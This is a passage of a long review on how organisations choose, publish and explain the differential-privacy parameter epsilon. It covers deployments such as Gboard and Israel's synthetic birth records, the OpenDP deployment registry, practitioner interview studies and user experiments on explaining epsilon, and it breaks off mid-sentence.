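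Google uses differential privacy to train the language models that predict the next word on Gboard, its phone keyboard. Khavkin and Toch list an ε of 0.99 for Brazilian Portuguese, 4.8 for American English and 6.8 for German, all with δ at 10⁻¹⁰, so the strength of the guarantee depends on the language people type in. Google states these guarantees in a variant of differential privacy that uses a different parameter, ρ (rho). The German model's ρ is 0.48, and anyone who mistakes that for ε will think the model is far more private than it is. For a newer feature that finds words missing from Gboard's dictionary, ε is 10 when measured on the phone and 0.32 when measured on Google's combined results. Both guarantees are for a single word, and a user can contribute 60 words in 60 days.

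Changing the unit that a guarantee covers can make it look stricter than it is. Google's engineers tested the software behind Google Trends with an ε of 6 for everything a simulated user did, then deployed it with an ε of 2 for each query. The epsilons add up to 8 for someone whose searches count towards four trending queries, yet Khavkin and Toch describe the change as a tightening.

All of these organisations published a number, but Desfontaines keeps a separate list of others that left out the epsilon, the unit or both. Google described the epsilon of an Android feature for selecting text only as "in the hundreds". It has also used differentially private synthetic data to train a safety classifier that checks the output of a language model on phones, but has reported no parameters. If organisations are more willing to publish low epsilons than high ones, the true medians are higher than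 the ones in the survey.

### Choosing by precedent

In 2017, Apple defended its epsilon values as consistent with those proposed in the research community. That is hard to reconcile with an academic median of 0.1, unless Apple meant research on local systems, where epsilons tend to be higher. Six of the 32 commercial deployments in the survey have a similar justification.

Israel's Ministry of Health gave a more specific reason for its choice when it released synthetic records in 2024, based on the country's live births in 2014. It said it had aimed for a total ε below 10, "considering past real-world differentially private releases as a benchmark", and it cited Desfontaines's list for those releases. The final value was 9.98. Desfontaines has since added it to the list, so other organisations can now use it as a benchmark.

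Kulynych's *Goodbye (ε,δ), hello μ!* reports an informal convention in machine learning that any epsilon below 10 is generally acceptable. One of the academic papers in the survey uses 10 as the point where privacy becomes weak. The number has no special mathematical significance. An epsilon of 9.98 is therefore acceptable under the convention but about where the other paper considers privacy weak, and at that value the general bound still allows a suspicion of 1% to become near certainty.

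The ministry did better than most by giving a reason for its epsilon. But the past releases it used as a benchmark had budgets for a day, a month, a query or a typing event, whereas its own covers a birth in a dataset that it published once. A precedent would be more convincing if someone had tried hard to attack the earlier release and failed, but a list of epsilon values doesn't record whether this has happened. Nevertheless, *A Community-Driven Differential Privacy Deployment Registry* (Altman, Ayalde and colleagues, 2025) observes that the few published values "are becoming de facto benchmarks" for engineers who design new systems.

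### Why large values are common

Desfontaines, writing as Ted, concedes that epsilons above 5 don't look great on paper, but thinks they can still be a reasonable choice. High values are partly due to loose accounting, as with the hypothetical hospital model whose epsilon fell from 42 to 21. Better theorems have lowered the epsilon for LinkedIn's audience service, and a tighter conversion formula reduced several values on Desfontaines's list. These changes didn't make anyone's data safer. Loose accounting also can't justify a high epsilon for a release as simple as a single table of counts, because the best possible accounting is already known.

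The worst case may also apply to only a few people. Facebook's dataset on shared links has an ε of 1.69 across all types of activity, but only for 96.6% of users. The rest, who were the most active, have a weaker guarantee. For any one type of activity, 99% of users have an ε of 0.41.

LinkedIn and the US Census Bureau report attacking their own systems before choosing epsilon, LinkedIn for its statistics on individual posts and the Bureau for the 2020 census. This approach starts from what an attacker could learn, unlike choosing a value to meet an accuracy target or follow a precedent.

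Desfontaines's main argument is that an organisation that rejects a large epsilon rarely keeps the data to itself. It usually falls back on improvised anonymisation, which has no proved limit on the privacy loss. Desfontaines writes, "I'd rather have a large privacy budget than an infinite one!" John Abowd, a former chief scientist of the Census Bureau, describes first bounding the privacy loss, then working to lower it. If someone later finds a practical attack, the organisation can reduce epsilon without redesigning the system. In the meantime, its staff learn to think about cumulative risk, which may make the next release stricter.

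Lowering epsilon later does not protect people whose data have already been released, so it works better for a continuing service than for a single release. When the proved limit on an attacker's confidence is close to certainty, the case for differential privacy rests on its record against real attacks rather than on the theorem.

Abowd's second step should also have lowered epsilons by now, but Khavkin and Toch find that they have risen over the last five years among both companies and governments. This is weak evidence, because their trend lines rest on few data points with mixed units and newer systems often attempt harder analyses. Gboard is a counterexample, since Desfontaines reports a ρ between 0.25 and 1.86 for some of its models and between 0.014 and 0.15 for more recent ones.

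A regulator may still choose a method without a formal guarantee. In 2026, the European Commission decided how Google must share anonymised search data with its competitors, and Desfontaines worked on the method as a paid adviser. *How and why Google will share anonymized search data with their competitors* explains that Google must delete any query containing a word that fewer than 50 people searched for in the past year. Google must also make location and device details vague enough that at least 1,000 users share them. Recipients sign contracts that forbid re-identification, and auditors check on them every year. Formal guarantees such as differential privacy's would have been "largely incompatible" with useful data. This may be consistent with preferring a large budget to an infinite one, because the recipients here are few and have a lot to lose, whereas anyone can download a public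 table. But it does mean that a provable bound isn't always better than none, even for someone who argues for large epsilons.

### A public registry

In a 2019 paper subtitled "Expose Your Epsilons!", Cynthia Dwork, Nitin Kohli and Deirdre Mulligan proposed an Epsilon Registry to remedy this scattered and incomplete reporting. It would be a public record of how organisations had implemented differential privacy, from which others could learn to make sound choices. For several years, Desfontaines's list was the closest thing to such a registry. *Practitioners' Perspectives on a Differential Privacy Deployment Registry* (2025) calls the list well known and trusted, but notes that it depends on a single maintainer and omits much of what readers need to understand a deployment.

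Each entry in the Differential Privacy Deployments Registry is a "deployment card" that gives the epsilon with its unit, the mechanism, the intended use of the data and the reasons for the choices. The start-up Oblivious built a first prototype of the registry in 2024. Nanayakkara, Ghazi and Vadhan developed it further at Harvard, filled their own research version with 21 deployments and tested it with practitioners, as they describe in *Launching the Differential Privacy Deployments Registry* (2025). The public registry opened in September 2025 and had more than 30 entries by December. It is hosted by OpenDP, an open-source software project led from Harvard.

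Readers cannot learn from OpenDP's *Deployments Registry* whether 9.98 was a good choice, because it sorts entries into tiers by how much detail they disclose, not by the quality of the deployment. *Launching a Community-Driven Registry for DP Deployments* (Howarth, 2026) describes a governance plan in which an editorial board would check whether entries are complete but would not judge the deployments. This is probably wise, since experts would disagree about quality, and organisations would be less likely to submit their values if those values were publicly graded. But it leaves readers to draw their own conclusions from what others did, and some practitioners who tried the prototype worried that popular but poor choices would become standards.

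NIST has proposed to host the registry permanently through a public working group. It published a draft plan in September 2025 and took comments until 5 December. In February 2026, Howarth of NIST expected a revised paper around April, a public hosting plan around June and a launch around August. OpenDP's *References and resources* records that the group was still revising the paper in March. In August, the version history for Altman and colleagues' report listed only the September 2025 draft, and it is unclear whether the launch went ahead.

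Politics may have made it harder for NIST to host a registry. Dwork (2026) recounts in *An American privacy emergency* that on 4 June 2026 the US Secretary of Commerce restricted the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis to older methods of protecting confidentiality and banned added noise from their statistics. NIST belongs to the same department. The order's detailed rules address only those two bureaus, so they don't stop NIST from hosting one. But under the order, any use of such noise is inconsistent with the department's policies, which makes it awkward for the department to host a registry of systems that mostly depend on noise.

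### Has publication changed any value?

Altman and colleagues hope that comparison will push organisations towards stronger protection. It could just as easily lead to weaker protection, if an engineer who had planned to use an ε of 3 sees that others used 10 and chooses a higher value.

Israel's birth records are the clearest case of published epsilon values influencing a later one. It is unknown what the ministry would have chosen without them, so the published values may have led it to choose a lower epsilon or made it more willing to go as high as 9.98. Gboard's values fell after Google had begun to publish them, but this may be due more to better algorithms than to outside scrutiny.

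Publication has more clearly improved the descriptions of guarantees. Google researchers once shared data on movement within cities with an ε of 0.66 but did not state what unit it covered. Readers could easily have assumed that it covered everything about a person. Other researchers pointed out that it covered only whether someone had travelled between two particular areas, each about 1.3 square kilometres, in a given week. The Google researchers then published a clarification, which changed neither ε nor the protection. Desfontaines's correction of the OhmConnect figure was of the same kind.

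Critics can also use a published epsilon to argue against differential privacy. Tech Policy Press' *A Counterproposal to Google's Approach to Anonymizing Search Data* cites the epsilon of the US census, which it puts at around 40, as a reason not to use the method for search queries. It calls that level of protection almost indistinguishable from no anonymisation and recommends filtering and legal safeguards instead. This argument depends on the census epsilon being public, which gives other organisations a reason to disclose less.

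Data subjects have had no direct influence on any of these epsilon values. Khavkin and Toch found no deployment in which they could tell the organisation how much privacy they wanted, although designs such as Apple's could in principle let each user set their own epsilon. Dwork said in Harvard SEAS's *Privacy Goes Public With New Database* that using differential privacy is always a policy decision, not a technical one, yet general audiences still ask first how to choose epsilon. Researchers would have to compare the values organisations choose before and after consulting the registry to find out whether it affects their choices. OpenDP has invited such studies.

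## What do practitioners say about choosing and reading epsilon?

Organisations that publicly explain their choice of epsilon rarely do so in more than a sentence or two. Several groups of researchers have learned more by interviewing the people who choose these values or watching them use the software. The studies are small, with 11 to 24 participants each, but they cover most of the jobs that involve dealing with epsilon.

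### How early adopters chose

*Differential Privacy in Practice* (Dwork, Kohli and Mulligan, 2019) reports on telephone interviews, each about two hours long, with 11 people at seven organisations. These were all the organisations the researchers knew to be using differential privacy in 2016, when they held the interviews. Three were technology companies, and the rest worked in government, telecommunications, energy and academic research. All the interviewees had worked closely on their organisation's system, so they probably understood epsilon as well as anyone in industry did at the time.

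Practitioners chose epsilon in very different ways. Some ran simulations and settled on a value that kept the results accurate enough for the product. Others started from an earlier system and worked out which epsilon would give the same accuracy. Another approach was to estimate how often the facts about a person change and how likely an attacker was to identify that person from repeated reports, then choose an epsilon that gave enough protection. One interviewee called a total epsilon of 0.1, with delta at 10⁻⁵, "an arbitrary choice".

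The arbitrary value, ε = 0.1, was also very safe. Ignoring δ, it lets an attacker's odds grow by at most 11%. Another organisation was considering 1, 2 or 4 for a year of data, and at 4 the odds can grow up to 55-fold. People in a dataset are just as safe with an arbitrary 0.1 as with a carefully derived one. But the arbitrary choice may cause trouble later, if a colleague asks for more accurate results and nobody can explain why ε should stay at 0.1.

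Dwork and colleagues thought only the attacker-based approach put privacy ahead of usefulness. Its users found they had accuracy to spare and could make do with a smaller sample of the data. It was also the only approach that required understanding what could happen to people at a given epsilon. The others required knowing only whether a higher or lower epsilon is safer.

Ten years after those interviews, *Big data, differential privacy, and national statistical organisations* (2026) still calls for more real examples of privacy budgets set by rigorous methods. It also points out that statistical agencies are public institutions, so their epsilon has to reflect the public's views on privacy and the usefulness of the data, and engineers can't learn those views from a simulation.

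### Twelve experts and their limits

In 2024, Dibia and colleagues interviewed experts from ten organisations who had an average of 7.5 years' experience with differential privacy. For the recruitment survey's two test questions, respondents had to give the total privacy loss from two releases with epsilons of 0.1 and 0.5, and say whether 0.1 or 1.0 gives stronger privacy. Someone could answer both correctly without any idea of what an attacker might learn at a total epsilon of 0.6.

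The suggested values ran from 0.001 to 20, and Dibia and colleagues attribute specific upper limits to eight of the experts. The last column of the table shows the belief formula applied to those limits, assuming δ is zero.

| Upper limit for ε | Experts | Highest belief from a prior of 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | 86% |
| 10 | 2 | over 99.9% |
| 1 or 2 for simple data, 20 for complex data | 1 | 23% or 45% for simple data, over 99.9% for complex data |

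The first row covers only 12 experts, whom the researchers found through their own contacts, a mailing list and recommendations, so it shouldn't be read as the profession's view. Even if they had been a random sample, five out of 12 would be compatible with anything from about 15% to 72% of all experts.

The expert in the last row accepted a higher limit for complex data, such as tables with many columns. Such data need a larger epsilon to stay useful because the budget has to cover more statistics. But people have more to lose when a table has many columns about them, so the higher limit is better explained by what is achievable than by what is safe. Another expert, one of the five in the first row, made a similar distinction, saying that general guidance suggests at most 1 or 0.5 but values in industry are higher.

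The most negative comment also came from one of those five. This expert said of privacy parameters that "In practice, it's close to useless", because deployments end up with very large values whose guarantees "are also not comforting". Of the ten experts who rated epsilon's importance for technical users, only this one considered it unimportant. The complaint is more about the size of the values than about whether anyone can interpret them, since only someone who can interpret a large epsilon will find it uncomforting. The same expert wanted organisations to report the results of real attacks as well, but warned that such results often describe the average case and can understate the worst one.

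Several experts complained that discussions focus on epsilon at the expense of everything else. Seven named the unit of privacy as a neglected topic, four named the algorithm's other settings and measures of accuracy, and one named the separate budgets for individual attributes, which can be much smaller than the total.

Delta gets less attention than epsilon, but experts' advice on it differs enough to matter. One expert suggested 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁶ and another 1/(n log n), where n is the number of people in the data. Both are reasonable for a dataset of 10,000 people. A third, who may have misspoken, gave 1/√n as a practical guideline, and Dibia and colleagues include it in their table of recommended values for technical readers, next to an ideal epsilon of 4 or less. For 10,000 people, 1/√n is 0.01, which would allow an analysis to expose about 100 of them every time it ran.

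Dibia and colleagues also give ranges for an attacker's error rates. If an attacker is willing to wrongly flag 1%, 5% or 10% of the people who are not in the data, protection counts as strong when the attacker can detect only 10% to 30% of the people who are in it, and as meaningful at 40% to 70%. At ε = 4, the most popular limit, the general upper bound on detection is 55% for an attacker who accepts 1% false positives, which is within the meaningful range. The bound rises to 98% if the attacker accepts 5%. ε = 4 therefore guarantees meaningful protection by the study's own standard only against an attacker who accepts few false positives, although particular mechanisms can protect people better than these general bounds.

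All of the experts knew whether a higher or lower epsilon is safer, and several could reason about the consequences of a particular value. They disagreed about whether a value was good enough for its purpose. Part of the disagreement is legitimate, because they had different data and uses in mind. But the error-rate figures suggest that some of it comes from experts setting limits on epsilon without working out what those limits permit.

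### Choosing by comparison

For *Practitioners' Perspectives on a Differential Privacy Deployment Registry*, Nanayakkara, Ghazi and Vadhan watched 16 practitioners use their research version of the deployment registry. Fourteen had doctorates, and the group's median self-rated familiarity with differential privacy was 5 out of 5. In sessions of about an hour, the participants thought aloud while they examined a deployment they knew, identified a good one and a poor one, planned a new one and looked for emerging norms.

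These participants generally read epsilon together with the unit of privacy, without the fixation on epsilon that Dibia and colleagues' experts complained about. One explained that a guarantee covering a user for a single day becomes "vacuous" against an attacker who can watch the same user for long enough. Two wanted to see every pair of epsilon and delta that a system satisfies, and one of them explained that a single pair is a very poor guide to the chance of a successful attack. The participants also considered whether the data product was worth having at all.

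When planning a deployment, though, ten of the 16 participants looked for similar ones to use as a reference. They disagreed about what made a deployment similar. Some searched for the same kind of product, such as summary statistics, and others for the same kind of data or a dataset of similar size. One participant said having a lower epsilon than an equally sensitive release would be a sign of "doing something right". Another would aim to be among the strictest 5% or 10% of deployments in the registry if the results stayed accurate enough.

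Both rules require the user to know only whether a higher or lower epsilon is safer, and both depend on earlier organisations having chosen sensibly. If every comparable release has an epsilon of 20, an epsilon of 15 satisfies the first rule. So people who could explain what a guarantee allows an attacker to do still planned to choose epsilon by comparison with other releases. The two may be compatible, because knowing what an attacker could do doesn't determine how much risk to accept, and precedents at least show how much others have accepted. The researchers had also given participants a registry and asked them to use it, so the study can't show how often practitioners choose this way without being prompted.

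Several participants took the registry's tiers as a sign of quality, even though the researchers had told everyone that the tiers did not measure it. One assumed that an organisation had made a worse decision wherever it gave no details. An organisation that wants to impress other specialists may therefore do worse by withholding its epsilon than by publishing a mediocre one.

Some of the same people may have taken part in both studies. Nanayakkara and colleagues work on OpenDP and recruited through their professional contacts, while Dibia and colleagues recruited partly through OpenDP's mailing list. Agreement between the two studies is therefore weaker evidence than if they had sampled separate communities.

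### Explaining the budget to everyone else

Engineers who understand epsilon usually work with people who don't. Three of Dwork and colleagues' interviewees, each at a different organisation, said a privacy budget was hard to explain. One said that non-technical colleagues struggled to accept that the budget had run out and that they could ask no more questions of the data. Unlike a financial budget, a privacy budget can't be increased for a good project without weakening the guarantee.

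Simulations persuaded product teams, while theorems did little. Some interviewees built demonstrations with sliders, so that colleagues could watch the noisy results approach the true ones as the sample grew. These won support by showing that the results would still be useful. They did not show what an attacker could learn, so a manager could be convinced without learning anything about the protection.

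In *Illuminating the Landscape of Differential Privacy*, Panavas, Sarker and colleagues interviewed 18 professionals who had worked on real deployments and found similar problems. They divided the work into five stages and later checked this description with five more practitioners. Successful deployments needed people with different kinds of expertise, who used charts to learn the theory, discuss parameters and judge the noisy results. The charts often failed because their audiences differed so much in background and concerns. Panavas and colleagues therefore describe people by both their technical skill and their knowledge of differential privacy, since an excellent database engineer can be a beginner at interpreting epsilon.

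In many companies, epsilon never comes up. For *Lessons Learned* (2023), Garrido, Liu and colleagues interviewed 19 data analysts and engineers and five data stewards, who control access to data, at nine major companies that had not deployed differential privacy. Most of the analysts and engineers had never come across it, and only two had some non-technical familiarity, so the researchers explained the idea before asking their questions. The companies relied on older methods such as deleting names, shortening GPS coordinates and replacing exact ages with ranges. Analysts often waited a long time for permission to use sensitive data.

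Garrido and colleagues conclude that differential privacy could shorten those waits and that the remaining obstacles are mainly engineering problems. The second conclusion seems optimistic, because nobody in the sample had yet had to choose an epsilon or defend one to a colleague. The sample also had limited variety, because although it covered nine companies, ten of the analysts and all five stewards worked for the same corporation.

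Researchers who use protected data may be no better prepared. Dibia and colleagues cite a survey in which economists had little awareness of differential privacy, were not convinced it was needed, and were unsure how to judge whether a protected dataset was accurate enough for their work.

### When the software supplies the number

Tool designers have tried to make this expertise unnecessary. *Usable Differential Privacy* (Murtagh, Taylor and colleagues, 2018) tested PSI, a tool meant for researchers with no special training in computer science, statistics or privacy. In its successor, DP Creator, a researcher who wants to share data can select a sensitivity category, and the software fills in epsilon and delta. For information that could cause "risk of material harm", for example, it sets ε to 1 and δ to 10⁻⁶. Users can also enter their own values.

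Sarathy, Song and colleagues (2023), in *Don't Look at the Data!*, watched 19 people use a prototype of DP Creator. Nine were academic researchers and ten managed data archives, and none had direct experience with differential privacy. Nine of the 19 acted as depositors, who set the total budget and publish statistics, and the other ten acted as analysts, who divide a budget that somebody else has set.

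Participants quickly understood that giving a statistic more of the budget makes it more accurate, and they debated aloud whether an extra statistic was worth it. They found the meaning of the parameters much harder to understand. One depositor said, "Not being a specialist, I would go with the default values anyways". Another found epsilon easier to understand than delta, which meant little to someone who had not studied probability. Participants with more statistical training were comfortable with the symbols but wanted more explanation before they would use the tool on real data.

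The default may be acceptable. An ε of 1 is stricter than the median of 2.7 that Khavkin and Toch found for companies, so a depositor who chose the right category without understanding ε could still get a stronger guarantee than many professionals provide. The designers must then understand ε on the depositor's behalf. Sarathy and colleagues, some of whom helped design DP Creator, consider the preset values reasonable but acknowledge that no consensus supports them.

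Defaults for epsilon did not prevent participants from making mistakes with other settings. The software needs a minimum and maximum for each variable to limit the noise. One participant entered an unnecessarily wide range for income, hoping to hide this sensitive variable better. Sarathy and colleagues treat this as a misconception, because the guarantee depends only on the privacy parameters. But the participant was partly right. A wider range does add noise, which makes individual incomes harder to infer but also makes the result less accurate. Another participant could not tell whether a variable ran from 0 to 1 or from 0 to 100, guessed too high and got a histogram that was impossible to interpret.

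Analysts normally fix such errors by trying again, which is also the most natural way to learn what a setting does. Under differential privacy, however, every new attempt on the real data uses up more of the privacy budget. One participant worried throughout about having enough budget left for later analyses. Practising on invented or public data would avoid this problem.

Some participants would rather not have made the decisions. One thought that researchers without training would avoid the tool for fear of harming their careers, and an archivist wanted to consult lawyers before offering it to anyone. Poor understanding of the parameters may therefore prevent data from being shared, as well as lead to weak guarantees. Sarathy and colleagues recommend that trained administrators oversee the privacy parameters. But they could not observe what participants would have released on their own,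 because they required an ε of 0.1 for the two who used real data and corrected any mistake that might have compromised privacy.

Ngong, Stenger and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Usability of Differential Privacy Tools with Data Practitioners*, compared four open-source Python libraries by recruiting 24 data practitioners in the United States, some of whom already knew about differential privacy. Tumult Labs, which makes one of the tools, advertises in its own *Evaluating the usability of differential privacy tools with data practitioners* that 83% of those who tried its product completed three tasks within an hour, although none had used it before. If the researchers divided the participants evenly, that is five people out of six. This is a good sign for the software, but a person can complete an analysis correctly without being able to tell whether its epsilon is a good choice.

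### A label for guarantees

Dibia and colleagues interviewed 12 experts to design a privacy label modelled on food nutrition labels. Eleven liked the idea of a standard format. Ten supported the proposed two layers, with a simple summary first and technical details behind it. The other two wanted a third layer in between, because a demographer, for instance, needs more detail than the general public but less than a specialist in differential privacy.

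Four experts suggested showing some parameters as ranges or colours, and one of them had in mind the letter grades on energy labels. This would help a buyer who doesn't know whether an epsilon of 4 is high. But someone would have to decide where grade A ends, and the experts' limits for epsilon differ by a factor of five or more. A grade would also have to account for the unit of privacy, or a company could get a better grade just by changing the unit.

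The prototype displays the parameters of Wikipedia's page-view statistics without grading them. Each kind of parameter has an icon, and colours show which parameters are most important, with green marking the core ones. A reader used to traffic lights could easily take a green epsilon to mean a safe one, although it would be green at 0.7 or 70. Dibia and colleagues have not yet evaluated the label with users, and in an earlier version of their paper they described it as a label for experts. They leave open how to explain the parameters to everyone else, which was also the main point on which their experts agreed.

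## Do people share data differently when epsilon is explained?

People almost never choose the epsilon applied to their data, but they can often refuse to share the data, and a clear explanation might lead them to refuse more often when epsilon is high. Nanayakkara, Smart and colleagues (2023) tested this in *What Are the Chances?* with 963 adults in the United States. The explanations left out the symbol and the words "differential privacy", and described what a given epsilon would mean for a decision participants might face at work.

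### From epsilon to a manager's guess

Respondents imagined that their company was asking everyone on their team whether they felt adequately supported by their manager. They wanted to answer no, but the manager might retaliate by giving them a bad review or extra work, or by trying to get them fired. The manager would see only a noisy total of the "no" answers. Some respondents could skip the survey, while others had to answer but could lie.

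The scenario assumes a worst case in which the manager knows that everyone else will answer yes. The true total is then 1 if the employee says no and 0 otherwise. The company adds Laplace noise with a scale of 1/ε, so the reported total can be fractional or even negative. If the manager starts out 50% sure that the employee will say no, the best strategy is to guess "no" whenever the reported total is above 0.5. For an employee who did say no, the probability of that is

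Pr[total > 0.5] = 1 − ½e^(−ε/2)

For an employee who stayed out or lied, the probability is ½e^(−ε/2). At ε = 0.5, e^(−0.25) is about 0.78, which gives probabilities of 0.61 and 0.39. Respondents read that 61 out of 100 potential reports would lead the manager to believe they had said no if they did say no, and 39 would if they didn't. The explanation did not include the last column of the table, which applies the belief formula to the same manager.

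| ε | Reports pointing to "no" if the employee stays out or lies | If the employee says no | Manager's highest possible belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 48 in 100 | 52 in 100 | 52% |
| 0.5 | 39 in 100 | 61 in 100 | 62% |
| 2 | 18 in 100 | 82 in 100 | 88% |
| 4 | 7 in 100 | 93 in 100 | 98% |

The explanation uses "believe" for very different levels of certainty. At ε = 0.1, the manager is at most 52% sure, which is hardly grounds for retaliation. At ε = 4, half of the possible reports about an employee who said no are 1 or higher, and any of those makes the manager 98% sure. Using the same word for both makes a small epsilon sound more dangerous than it is.

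The odds also depend on what the manager believed beforehand, and Nanayakkara and colleagues show how to adjust the cut-off of 0.5 for other priors. If the manager had started out only 10% sure that the answer was "no", a report at ε = 2 could never have made that answer the more likely one, so the 82 in 100 would have dropped to zero. At ε = 4, the 93 in 100 would have dropped to 80.

### The worst explanation and the most sharing

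Except in two control groups, each respondent saw one value of epsilon in one of three forms. Some read the odds as text, and others also saw them as a grid of icons. A third group saw sample reports, with five possible totals if an employee took part and said no, and five if the employee didn't take part. One control group had no privacy protection, so the manager would learn the true total. The other read a general description of differential privacy that left out epsilon.

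To test comprehension, the researchers asked whether the manager was more likely to think respondents had said no if they really had, and whether the manager was more than twice as likely to think so. The odds of a higher score were 4.7 times as high with the text as with the sample reports, and 7.6 times as high with the text with icons. Scores were lower with the sample reports than in the scenario without protection, which involved no probabilities.

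The test favoured people who saw the odds, because they had just read "61" and "39" and needed only simple arithmetic to answer both questions. People who saw sample reports had to estimate the same odds from ten random numbers. One question was about the chances that the manager would get a higher number. People who saw the odds were also more likely than readers of the general description to feel they had enough information to decide, but they were no more confident in their decision or their understanding of the protection.

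People were less willing to share data as epsilon rose. Each additional unit of epsilon cut the odds of sharing by about a fifth (odds ratio 0.81, 95% confidence interval 0.74 to 0.89). If 70% of people were willing to share at ε = 0.1, about 51% would be willing at ε = 4. The description of the protection stayed the same while its strength changed, so people were responding to epsilon itself.

Respondents' willingness to share changed only modestly compared with the change in risk. At ε = 0.1, telling the truth adds 4 incriminating reports in 100, and at ε = 4 it adds 86. Some respondents had reasons for answering honestly that did not depend on epsilon. One refused to lie regardless of the outcome, and another thought an honest answer might improve conditions for colleagues.

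People who saw sample reports understood the risk least and shared the most. Their odds of sharing were about three times those of the group without protection and nearly four times those of people who had read the general description. People who saw the icons understood the risk best, but their odds of sharing were only about half those of the sample-report group.

Nanayakkara and colleagues suspect that this is related to how well equipped people felt to decide. People may also find a fractional or negative number of employees reassuring because it looks thoroughly scrambled, while the odds describe the outcome they fear. Whatever the reason, an organisation that only wants more data would get the most by using the explanation people understand least.

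This also makes the odds ratio of 0.81 harder to interpret. It is a single estimate for all three explanations, and the analysis did not relate sharing to each person's comprehension score. People can respond to a parameter without understanding it in the sense the researchers tested. For example, someone might have noticed that the sample totals varied more at ε = 0.1 than at ε = 4 and felt safer, without being able to answer either test question.

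### When people have already decided

In *Understanding Risks of Privacy Theater with Differential Privacy*, Smart, Sood and Vaccaro (2022) tested whether vague explanations could trick people into sharing data under a weak guarantee. They asked participants for what seemed to be their real browsing history. A script would supposedly check which of 200 websites each participant had visited in the past year, then randomly change some of the yes-or-no answers before anything left the browser.

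The chance of changing each answer was 49%, 25% or 1%, which gave an epsilon of 9, 220 or 920. These values are so large because they cover all 200 answers together. For a single website, epsilon is about 0.04, 1.1 or 4.6. An observer who was 50% sure that someone had visited a particular site could become at most 51%, 75% or 99% sure. A participant who read only that epsilon was 9 could not have known how well this hid any one visit.

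The 308 participants in the main experiment read one of three explanations. One was adapted from Uber and did not mention epsilon, and another was adapted from Apple and stated epsilon's value. The third, written by the researchers, stated roughly how many of the 200 answers would change. Before reading the explanation, participants said whether they would share their data, and afterwards they received what looked like a real request to share it. Those who agreed saw a progress bar for an upload that never took place, and the researchers revealed the deception at the end.

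About 76% of participants gave the same answer both times. Neither epsilon nor the choice of explanation had a significant effect on sharing, and a larger replication found none either. More participants switched from yes to no than from no to yes. The explanations may not have caused this shift, because the first question was hypothetical and the second seemed real. One participant who backed out found the upload itself "a little daunting".

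Only 36% had been unwilling to share at the start. The others often said they had nothing to hide, wanted to help or trusted the researchers. Someone who would share their browsing history with no protection has no reason to refuse when the protection is weak, so ignoring epsilon was consistent with their views. The value of epsilon could matter only to people who would refuse without protection but accept with enough of it, and some of the 36% would have refused under any conditions.

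None of the nine people who had first refused to share their data changed their minds after reading the clear explanation of the weakest protection. One would expect this if they had understood the explanation, but the replication did not confirm the pattern.

Many participants hadn't understood the protection. In an earlier experiment, Smart and colleagues tested four explanations on 365 people, and average comprehension scores ranged from 27% to 35%. Most participants thought they had understood well. Across both experiments, 59% knew that a thief who stole the data could not be certain which sites a person had visited. Only 29% in the first experiment and 39% in the second knew that this was also true of the researchers. People who think the researchers will see their true answers anyway have no reason to care how much noise is added.

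### Sharing after a description without a number

Some experiments never mention epsilon, so any extra sharing they produce is a response to reassurance. In *Towards Effective Differential Privacy Communication for Users' Data Sharing Decision and Comprehension*, Xiong, Wang and colleagues (2020) asked people to imagine installing a health app that requested 14 facts about them. Half were sensitive, such as drug use or income, and half were less so, such as height. For each fact, participants chose whether the app could use it only on their phone, also send it to a server, or not use it at all.

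In the first experiment, the researchers analysed the choices of 465 people. Descriptions of differential privacy did not increase sharing overall compared with a message about the app's benefits, but they made people more willing to send sensitive facts to the server. The analysis left out anyone who twice failed to recognise the description they had read, so the results apply to fairly attentive readers.

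Stronger protection did not produce a larger increase. Participants agreed to send 54% of the facts to the server under central differential privacy, where the company adds the noise, but only about 50% under the more protective local version, where the phone adds it. The descriptions had named organisations that used each technique, and the difference disappeared when Xiong and colleagues removed the names, so participants had apparently responded partly to the organisations.

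A later version told participants directly whether their privacy would depend on trusting the company. They refused to let the app use 13.6% of the facts under central differential privacy, which requires that trust, and 10.9% under local, which does not. The difference was small but in the right direction. Being told who could see the true answers seems to have helped participants more than a description of the noise did.

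Rachel Cummings and colleagues also studied descriptions that left out epsilon. Their Route Fifty article, *People want data privacy but don’t always know what they’re getting* (2020), reports a survey in which Americans were about twice as likely to say they would share data if told that differential privacy would protect it. The wording of the description made no difference. One in five respondents expected protection from lawful police searches, which many systems do not provide.

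The effect on sharing may be less reliable than this suggests. According to Smart and colleagues, a 2021 paper by the same researchers found that descriptions changed people's privacy expectations but had no significant effect on their willingness to share. If both results hold, a description can give people false expectations even when it does not persuade them to share.

More recently, researchers have tried to correct those expectations. In *Models Matter*, Smart, Nanayakkara and colleagues (2024) designed separate explanations for the local and central versions of differential privacy. Under the central version, hackers or dishonest staff may still obtain the original data if the company takes no other precautions (Smart, Nanayakkara and colleagues, 2025). An explanation of epsilon, however good, would not tell people about that risk.

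### Accepting a risk of one in 100,000

Weiss, Kreuter and Habernal (2023), in *To Share or Not to Share*, tried to find the highest epsilon that ordinary people would accept. Some of their 311 participants, most of whom lived in the United Kingdom, imagined giving their medical records to a non-profit organisation for research. The others imagined giving 30 days of chat messages for a free language-learning app. All participants read that misuse could occur in one out of a certain number of cases, then chose whether to share. Each did this 225 times with different odds.

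The researchers calculated the odds from epsilon and the number of people in the dataset. Overall, a majority agreed to share their data up to an epsilon of about 1.12. The threshold was 2.09 for medical records and 0.17 for chat messages. Weiss and colleagues conclude that people consider their messages more sensitive than their medical records. Participants may also have thought medical research was a better cause than a language app.

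These thresholds are easy to misread because they depend so heavily on the size of the dataset. The overall threshold was 0.31 for 10,000 people and 4.54 for 10 million. The odds are based on a formula for the highest probability that an attacker can identify one of n people:

1 / (1 + (n − 1)e^(−ε))

This is the belief formula with a prior of 1/n, which assumes the attacker initially considers all n people equally likely. With 10 million people and ε = 4.54, the probability is still only about one in 100,000. But an attacker who was already 50% sure about somebody, like the manager in the workplace survey, could become 99% sure at the same epsilon. Participants had accepted a very small risk from an attacker who knew almost nothing, so a developer who cited the study to justify ε = 4.54 in general would be going well beyond what they agreed to.

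The design also encouraged participants to respond to the odds, which were the only thing that changed over 225 decisions once they had read the scenario. In daily life, people usually see a request once, along with a company's name and a benefit they want.

### Learning what the noise does

Another way to explain epsilon is to let people watch what the noise does. Dekel, Cummings and colleagues (2022) did this in *The Privacy Elasticity of Behavior* with 328 people at Cornell University, in groups of eight. Each person divided $10 between themselves and a group fund that benefited everyone. They knew they would have to stand up at the end while an experimenter read out their contribution.

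The announcement was not always true. With probability p, it gave a random whole number of dollars from 0 to 10. This satisfies differential privacy with

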